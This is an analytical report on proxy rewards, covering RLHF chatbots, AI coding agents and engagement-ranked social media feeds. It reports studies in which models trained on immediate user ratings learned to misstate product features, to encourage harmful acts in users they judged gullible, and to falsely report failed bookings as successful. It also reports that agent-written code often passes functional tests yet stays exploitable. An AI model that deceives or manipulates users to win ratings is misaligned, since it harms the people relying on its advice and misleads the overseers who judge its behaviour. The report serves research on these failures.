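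*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent rewrote the part of a program that had contained the flaw, using a description of what the code should do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded. Six leading models produced working code on 74 to 91 percent of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1 percent. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which used other tasks, reports exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70 percent of the working code.

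In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to write a Java service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a problem with corrupt files that they revealed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it had used a file reader that lets an uploaded file determine which kinds of object the program creates, and its code failed all four security tests. Two other models used a safe version of the same reader. A reward based on the 14 functional tests would have scored all three solutions equally.

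Wu and colleagues built every task around a known vulnerability and favoured difficult ones, so their figures do not estimate how much agent-written code is unsafe in general. *Not All Agents Are Equal* used a cruder measure, checking for simple warning signs such as passwords written into the code, and found that the odds of containing one were 0.63 times as high for agent code as for human code.

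Part of the problem is that the prompts did not ask for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working and secure code rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, with little loss of function. Two other models improved by about 16 percentage points, and a fourth hardly improved. The added sentence did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a program should withhold from a user.

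Developers could add security tests to the reward, just as they can add old functional tests. But Wu and colleagues could write their security tests only because someone had already found each of the 150 vulnerabilities. If nobody has thought to test for a certain kind of flaw, the detection lag lasts until a reviewer or an attacker finds the flaw.

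## What happens when people rate advice before seeing how it turns out?

Software at least comes with tests that a computer can run. No such test exists for a chatbot's advice on which television to buy or whether to leave a job, so developers ask people, or models imitating people, which answers they prefer. The standard way to train on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters first compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits the raters' choices. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

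P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers now add other training material, such as answers that models write to fit a set of principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

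Raters usually give their verdict when the conversation ends. That is late enough for a joke, but the value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it, which the rater can only predict. A rating of this kind is foresight feedback. For advice that either works or fails, it comes to roughly

foresight rating ≈ p × (value if it works) + (1 − p) × (value if it fails)

where p is how likely the rater thinks success is after talking to the chatbot. Suppose a television has a 30 percent chance of having a feature the buyer needs, and is worth 1 to the buyer with the feature and −1 without it. An honest answer leaves the buyer expecting 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the buyer walks away. If the chatbot instead makes the buyer 95 percent sure of the feature, the buyer expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and is delighted. The television is the same. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by finding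 a better product or by raising p, and raising p is often easier.

Hindsight feedback is a rating that someone gives after seeing the outcome, so the chatbot can no longer gain by inflating p. Some methods, such as MONA, deliberately use foresight and reward an agent's steps according to an overseer's predictions. In RLHF, though, the chatbot being trained supplies much of the information that raters use to make their predictions.

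### Satisfied customers, wrong television

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in three simulated settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each, a customer has a firm requirement and three options. The chatbot can see a table of eight features for every option, some of them marked as unspecified, while the customer has to ask about them. The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the ratings. Each setting had 11,000 pairs of conversations for training and validation.

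Liang and colleagues also used the simulation to calculate how well the customer had actually done. A customer who buys nothing has a utility of 0, and one who buys something that fails the requirement has a utility of −1. Otherwise, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it.

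As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell in all three settings. For Llama-2-7B in the shop, satisfaction ended at an average of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility averaged −0.71. Since only a failed purchase counts below zero, at least 71 percent of customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. A second training method, which uses a fixed set of comparisons instead of new answers, gave a similar but milder result, with satisfaction of 0.95 and utility of −0.51.

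In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest option. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed that this option had the desired feature in 11.8 percent of cases where the table showed that it did not, and in 20.9 percent of cases where the table left it unspecified. After RLHF, the figures rose to 67.9 and 84.5 percent. The researchers also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability of each answer to estimate its belief. Those estimates changed much less than its claims to customers did, so the chatbot had not simply become worse at reading the table. A developer can make the same comparison as soon as training ends, without waiting for customer complaints.

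Checking claims for accuracy would miss some of the harm, because true statements can mislead. For example, an adviser might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its risks. Among the four kinds of misleading language in the follow-up, this selective truth-telling was associated with the largest loss of utility after RLHF. The loss was 0.89 points, up from 0.49 before RLHF, with the other three kinds held constant.

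### The same advice, rated twice

Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each participant was given a requirement for a product, asked one of two versions of Llama-3-8B about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

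| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differ by only about 0.05 standard deviations. By the rule n = 16/d², a developer would need about 6,400 people in each group to detect a real difference of that size, and would then choose the worse chatbot. The hindsight ratings differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, which 26 people in each group would be enough to detect. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction also did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

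The participants did not choose their requirements or spend their own money, and each worked through one of only ten scenarios. They also learned the outcome within minutes, whereas a real buyer might take weeks to discover the missing feature and might never connect it with the chatbot.

### Simulating the outcome before asking

The second chatbot in the table came from a method that Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical, so a model generates the outcomes instead. The procedure has five steps:

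1. A simulated customer consults the chatbots of two shops.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of the three options or nothing.
3. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, generates the result of the purchase, such as a television that turns out not to play 3D films.
4. Knowing the results, the customer decides which shop gave the better service.
5. Training continues as in ordinary RLHF, using these preferences.

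With this change, Llama-2-7B's utility in the shop rose from −0.71 to 0.18, and its satisfaction score fell from 0.97 to 0.41. The benefit also seemed to extend beyond shop conversations, the only kind used in training. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS.

The world model will make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation helps anyway. Under foresight feedback, the chatbot's answer changes the rater's prediction, so the chatbot gets higher ratings by making that prediction too optimistic. If developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot's claims can't affect whether the simulated television plays 3D films, so the chatbot gains nothing from a false claim. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with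 the chatbot's own, much weaker model, utility dropped only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

### Where a flawed simulator could still mislead

That argument deals with lies about a product, but the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys. Suppose a financial chatbot can recommend a savings account worth 2 to the client, or a fund worth −5 because it will probably crash. If the simulator leaves out the crash and values the fund at 4, nothing the chatbot says will change that value, but training will reward the chatbot for persuading the client to buy the fund. The simulator's errors can therefore favour bad advice even when they don't depend on what the chatbot says, and a chatbot under strong training pressure would probably find the options that the simulator overrates. The shopping task hardly tests for this, since the simulator only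 has to establish whether a product has a listed feature.

A related problem arises when the simulated outcome leaves out information. Liang and colleagues give an example from their own method. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight described the $950 one as the only suitable option. The customer bought it and got what they had asked for. The simulation showed results only for the purchased product, so it didn't reveal the $180 overpayment. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that reveals everything about all the options, which is possible in a simulated shop but rarely outside one.

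The simulated future also has to be long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the consequences after the first N steps can change a comparison between two ways of behaving. If γ is the discount factor and R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward for one step, the limit is

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With one step per day and γ = 0.99, a 30-day simulation could still miss differences worth up to 73 times R. The simulation would have to cover about 458 days to bring that limit below R. The proof also assumes that the outcomes shown are correct, but errors are likely to build up over a simulation that long.

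The experiments used small chatbot models from 2023 and 2024 and followed consequences only as far as a single purchase. Nobody has yet tested hindsight simulation on effects that take years, such as those of career advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the case. Although more capable models should make better simulators, they will also be better at finding a simulator's errors.

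The simulated customer is another possible source of error. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two agreed in all ten. That is encouraging, but a true agreement rate as low as about 74 percent could also produce this result, and choosing a television is an easy case.

Past events offer one way to check a simulator against reality without a long wait. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a forecasting model on events whose outcomes are already known, while giving it only the information available before they happened. This is harder to do with advice, because records show what happened to people who took a job but not what would have happened if they had turned it down.

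### Learning which users to mislead

Users usually reveal more about themselves to a model than raters employed by its developer do, and a model trained on users' thumbs-up ratings can learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

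In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while answering everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

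In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. A traveller might discover that there was no booking only at the airport, long after rating the conversation.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent such behaviour by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. This is probably harder to detect, because a user who stays at home never finds out that the tool failed. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 percent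 of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make developers think they had solved the problem.

The experiments show what training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users do. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and the behaviour did not get noticeably worse. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small and old by current standards.

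### Ratings from real users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which people discussed interpersonal conflicts with a chatbot. Participants rated flattering answers 0.38 points higher in quality than less flattering ones and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, by 1.06 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.51. Participants stated these intentions right after the conversation, so the experiment does not establish whether the relationships suffered.

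Anthropic's data cover far more people but don't come from an experiment. In the study introduced above, Sharma and colleagues used automatic classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. The classifiers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

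A few conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened, and their ratings depended on whether the user had noticed. Ratings were still above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's instructions, for example by sending a message it had written. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifiers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who regretted the advice a month later.

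A reward model need not match these preferences exactly. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite this kind of harmful answer. Selecting answers this way did not much change how often they were harmful. The researchers suggest training on long-term outcomes for users instead of immediate satisfaction.

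Few studies have followed up with users. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate their own conversations with chatbots immediately and again later, and obtained both ratings for 71 conversations. Only trust ratings changed significantly, mostly downwards. Some participants revised their ratings after running code the chatbot wrote or trying out its ideas. The evidence for the change in trust is weak, because the p-value was 0.045 and the study tested several qualities.

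A much larger trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different conversations with GPT-4o, a model for which OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in 2025. Of those who discussed a personal matter such as their health for 20 minutes, 75 percent later reported following the advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, this group's well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually.

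## Why did it take years to document the effects of engagement-based feeds?

Chatbot developers ask people to rate answers, whereas social media companies mostly infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Their recommender systems, which choose and order the posts each person sees, learn from engagement such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares. A company can measure these within minutes. It takes far longer to learn whether a feed has made its users angrier or lonelier, and people outside the company may have to wait even longer.

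### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, the system collects candidate posts, and a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this person is to respond to each one in various ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(emoji reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed. Real systems make many other adjustments, but the weights matter a great deal, and people at the company choose them.

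According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), Facebook's 2018 points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook used the points to measure its success and organised the feed to earn more of them.

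Suppose a feed used these points directly as weights. A reader has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 4 percent chance of reacting with "love" and a 1 percent chance of commenting. The photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.7. For a post that insults the reader's home town, the chances are 5 percent for a like, 2 percent for "angry" and 4 percent for a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.35. The feed ranks the insult above the photo, although the insult is expected to draw fewer than half as many responses.

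If the feed's purpose is friendly contact, ranking an insult first is a reward exploit, even if nobody intended it. The model learns which posts attract comments, and a comment in a quarrel earns as many points as a comment on a birthday post.

### What a test of a few weeks can miss

Before changing how its feed ranks posts, a company usually runs an A/B test, a randomised comparison between users of the old and new versions that lasts days or weeks. If engagement rises and users keep coming back, the company gives everyone the new version. A company with billions of users can detect tiny differences in anything it records automatically, so A/B tests are very good for measuring immediate effects on the people in the test.

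Moods and habits may change too slowly for a short experiment to detect. Suppose each week on a new ranking makes users lonelier by 0.002 standard deviations, and the effect builds up steadily. After two weeks the groups differ by 0.004, and by the rule n = 16/d² a company needs a million people in each group to detect that. Facebook could easily run a test that large, but it would have to ask everyone in it about loneliness, which clicks don't measure. After two years the difference would be 0.208, and about 370 people in each group would be enough. By then the company would normally have moved everyone to the new ranking, leaving no group to compare them with.

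Effects also spread beyond the people given the new ranking. If they comment more, their friends on the old ranking receive notifications and reply, so both groups comment more and the test understates the change. The test collects no data on people who don't use the app, such as the parents of a teenager who stays up scrolling.

The most serious gap in a test of a new ranking is probably that it misses how publishers and politicians respond. Suppose 20 percent of available posts are hostile, and a new ranking raises the odds of showing a hostile post by a quarter. Hostile posts then make up 23.8 percent of what users see, up from 20 percent under the old ranking. While only 1 percent of users have the new ranking, publishers have little reason to change what they write. After the launch, hostile posts reach more users, so publishers write more of them. If hostile posts grow to 40 percent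 of available posts, they make up 45.5 percent of what users see. The total rise is 25.5 percentage points, but the test showed only 3.8.

Keeping a small group on the old ranking after the launch would not reveal this, because the people in that group follow the same publishers. Forty percent of the posts they see would be hostile, and the comparison would show a difference of only 5.5 points. A company could launch the change in some countries before others, since politicians mostly write for their own country. But it would then have only a few countries to compare, each with its own elections and news.

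### Facebook's change of January 2018

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook's engineers began giving emoji reactions extra weight in 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* describes an early objection from an employee, who warned that users might see more controversial posts than agreeable ones. The employee made this prediction while the company was still preparing its larger change.

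In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as more connection with people and less consumption of media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal memos, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that users might eventually leave.

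The change worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests run in August 2018, time on the platform fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. One of the change's bad effects was therefore already detectable within months, using a different measurement.

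Content producers were adapting too. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while its news videos and articles on animals struggled. He cited a post about white people that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

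These accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Still, publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also found that users considered posts from close contacts more meaningful, but concluded that the harm from rewarding reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

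From April 2019 onwards, staff proposed corrections, including a reduction in the extra score that a post received if the system predicted further comments and shares as it passed from person to person. Early tests suggested that reducing this score limited false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for posts on civic matters and health. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced the interaction measure, which was the proxy reward that the change was meant to correct.

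Facebook also reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction, eventually to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes internal research that found posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic comments or low-quality news. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people had used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight on reactions had mostly promoted posts that people loved. This is a fair point about the total effect, but a publisher still gained as much from angering a reader as from pleasing one, and more from starting an argument in the comments.

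The first public evidence from inside the company came in May 2020, when *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) quoted a 2018 presentation warning that Facebook's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. Facebook defended itself the next day, as NDTV reported. The documents on the January 2018 change itself appeared in September 2021, in Hagey and Horwitz's article. Frances Haugen, a former employee who had copied thousands of internal documents, testified to Congress the following month.

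Facebook disputed the conclusions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Fortune (2021) reported that, in reply to Haugen, the company called the documents a "curated selection" from millions and denied putting profit before safety.

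### YouTube's change to watch time

In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people would watch for longer over videos that they would only click on. This addressed an exploit of the earlier ranking by views, in which an uploader could profit from a misleading title because the view counted before the viewer felt cheated. Watch time extended the evaluation window, the period whose results count towards the score, from the click to the end of viewing. It still left out what people believed or did afterwards.

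YouTube later added surveys of viewer satisfaction. In January 2019, almost seven years after the original change, it said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos claiming the earth is flat.

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations until 2013, has said that he and some colleagues proposed ways to show users more varied videos and that managers did not adopt them. In February 2018 the Guardian published his analysis of the videos YouTube had recommended before the 2016 US election. Google rejected his method and conclusions. The date of the first internal warning at YouTube comes from one former employee's account, while Facebook's documents provide a much fuller record.

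| Change | First internal warning | First public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: meaningful social interactions, January 2018 | Late 2017, as a prediction; summer 2018, from surveys (about 6 months after the change) | May 2020, on divisive content in general (2 years 4 months); September 2021, on this change (3 years 8 months) |
| YouTube: watch time, 2012 | By 2013, by Chaslot's account (about 1 year) | February 2018 (about 6 years) |

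### How much of the wait was due to slow harm?

Detailed evidence about Facebook's change took 44 months to reach the public. User surveys had shown a problem after about six months, and the researchers' report on political parties came after 15, so Facebook had evidence of harm that the public lacked for at least 29 months. Some of the delay would have remained even if Facebook had published every memo immediately, because the harm took time to develop as publishers and parties learned what the new ranking rewarded.

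Harm to mental health may build up much more slowly. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes two plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, who say they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and other platforms at about 9. They blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for habits they developed over years. An A/B test lasting a few weeks could not have followed anyone for that long.

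Other evidence was gathered quickly but stayed inside the company. In 2020 Facebook and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The public learned of this only in November 2025, when lawyers for US school districts described the study in a court filing, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports. The effect had appeared within a week, so slow harm does not explain the five-year delay.

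The filing alleges that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended the research because it disliked the result. It also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee compared silence about the findings to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Stone replied that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on selected quotations. When the filing appeared, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

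Researchers outside Facebook could not easily have found these effects, because only the company could give randomly chosen users a different ranking and see which posts each user had been shown. Outsiders could analyze public posts. For example, the risk firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 percent over 15 months. But that period began with the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could have made people angrier under any ranking. Even the leaked documents were incomplete, and Gizmodo, which published some of them, called them fragmented.

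Better access would not have ended the scientific disagreement. Participants in Project Mercury knew they had left Facebook, and many had probably heard that Facebook was bad for them, which could have influenced their answers. Meta's internal objection that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results is therefore reasonable, although one of its researchers insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. People who leave Facebook also lose everything else on it, from friends' messages to advertisements, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of ranking. Independent experiments have since found small average improvements in mood among people who leave. If Facebook had published its result in 2020, other researchers could have started checking it then.

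### Courts and regulators

Lawsuits have since made more of the companies' internal evidence public. On 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026), a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had harmed a young user, and awarded her $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

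The verdict concerns one person and the design of whole services, so it cannot show how much harm ranking by engagement causes. Thousands of similar cases are pending, but none of the next ones selected for trial has produced a verdict. The second Los Angeles trial was meant to test the claims of the two teenagers who started using YouTube as small children. Both teenagers had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and they settled with Meta by 30 October. Snap, the last defendant, settled soon afterwards, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies.

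Government cases have involved far larger sums. In early August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Scripps News, *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Claims Journal puts the total at up to $18 billion, counting settlements with nearly every state and territory. Meta also faces a separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, which it said it would appeal. That penalty is not evidence about feeds, because it followed a jury's finding that Meta had misled users about privacy and hate speech.

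The companies deny having designed their platforms to addict young people, and say they have made them safer. Legal Reader reports that Google also says YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network, and that it offers families tools for controlling children's use. A settlement leaves the factual dispute open, because no jury decides whether the product caused the harm.

European regulators can act before an injured user wins a case, because the EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission opened an investigation of Meta in May 2024. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and had disregarded information about how long minors used its apps at night (European Commission,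 *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

The Commission based this view partly on Meta's internal data and documents, which most outside researchers cannot obtain. It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen breaks and make recommendations depend less on engagement. Meta can still respond before any final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

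Two European Commission proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The Digital Fairness Act would give users an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*).

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It also argues that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. These are serious objections to the word "addictive", but a feature can make a teenager lose sleep without causing a diagnosable disorder.

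The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. If they adopt it as proposed, its rules will apply 12 months after it enters into force. The rules could therefore apply no earlier than late 2027, more than nine years after Facebook changed its feed.

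## What have experiments on engagement-based feeds shown?

Researchers outside the social media companies have tested some of the claims made in leaked documents and lawsuits. In some experiments, a company altered volunteers' feeds and shared the data with academics. In others, researchers worked without the company's help by paying people to leave a platform or change a setting, or by giving them a browser extension that rearranged the posts in their feeds.

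Most of the large experiments took place around US elections and measured political attitudes. A commonly measured outcome is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party or its supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### What the ranking selects

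Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose with the tweets that users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users, the first ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

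For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones (by 0.06), but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. If the purpose of a feed is to show people what they would choose on reflection, Twitter's selection of political tweets was a reward exploit. Researchers could detect it with a survey question, without waiting for any harm to develop.

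Ranking by the answers to that question might also show people fewer tweets from the other political side. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A real platform could choose from far more tweets, so it might find civil ones from the other side that people wanted to read.

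Facebook's ranking had more mixed effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Compared with users who had the normal ranking, the users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content.

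### Political attitudes in the 2020 experiments

The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, disagreement over political issues or political knowledge. This experiment was one of several that Meta ran with outside academics in 2020. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), participants then saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. They also used Facebook a little less, spending 64 percent more time on it than the average US user, while the control group spent 73 percent more. Polarization did not change measurably, and participants showed signs of knowing less about the news.

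Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether "echo chambers" make people more extreme. For three months, they reduced the share of posts that came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. None of eight political attitudes changed measurably among the 23,377 participants, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. One possible reason is that political posts made up only 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw.

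Removing Facebook altogether is a stronger test. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 percent of the participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

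People who left Facebook signed fewer petitions and posted less about politics online, and an index of their political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations. Their ability to recognise recent news events also fell, by 0.098 standard deviations. They may have become better at spotting false stories, but this result was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Leaving had no significant effect on affective polarization, voter turnout or whether people considered the election legitimate. Allcott and colleagues could rule out an effect on disagreement over issues larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

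An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, had a different result. Deactivating Facebook reduced disagreement over issues by 0.10 and affective polarization by a statistically insignificant 0.06. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that leaving Facebook makes less difference. The two studies also asked about different issues.

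### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

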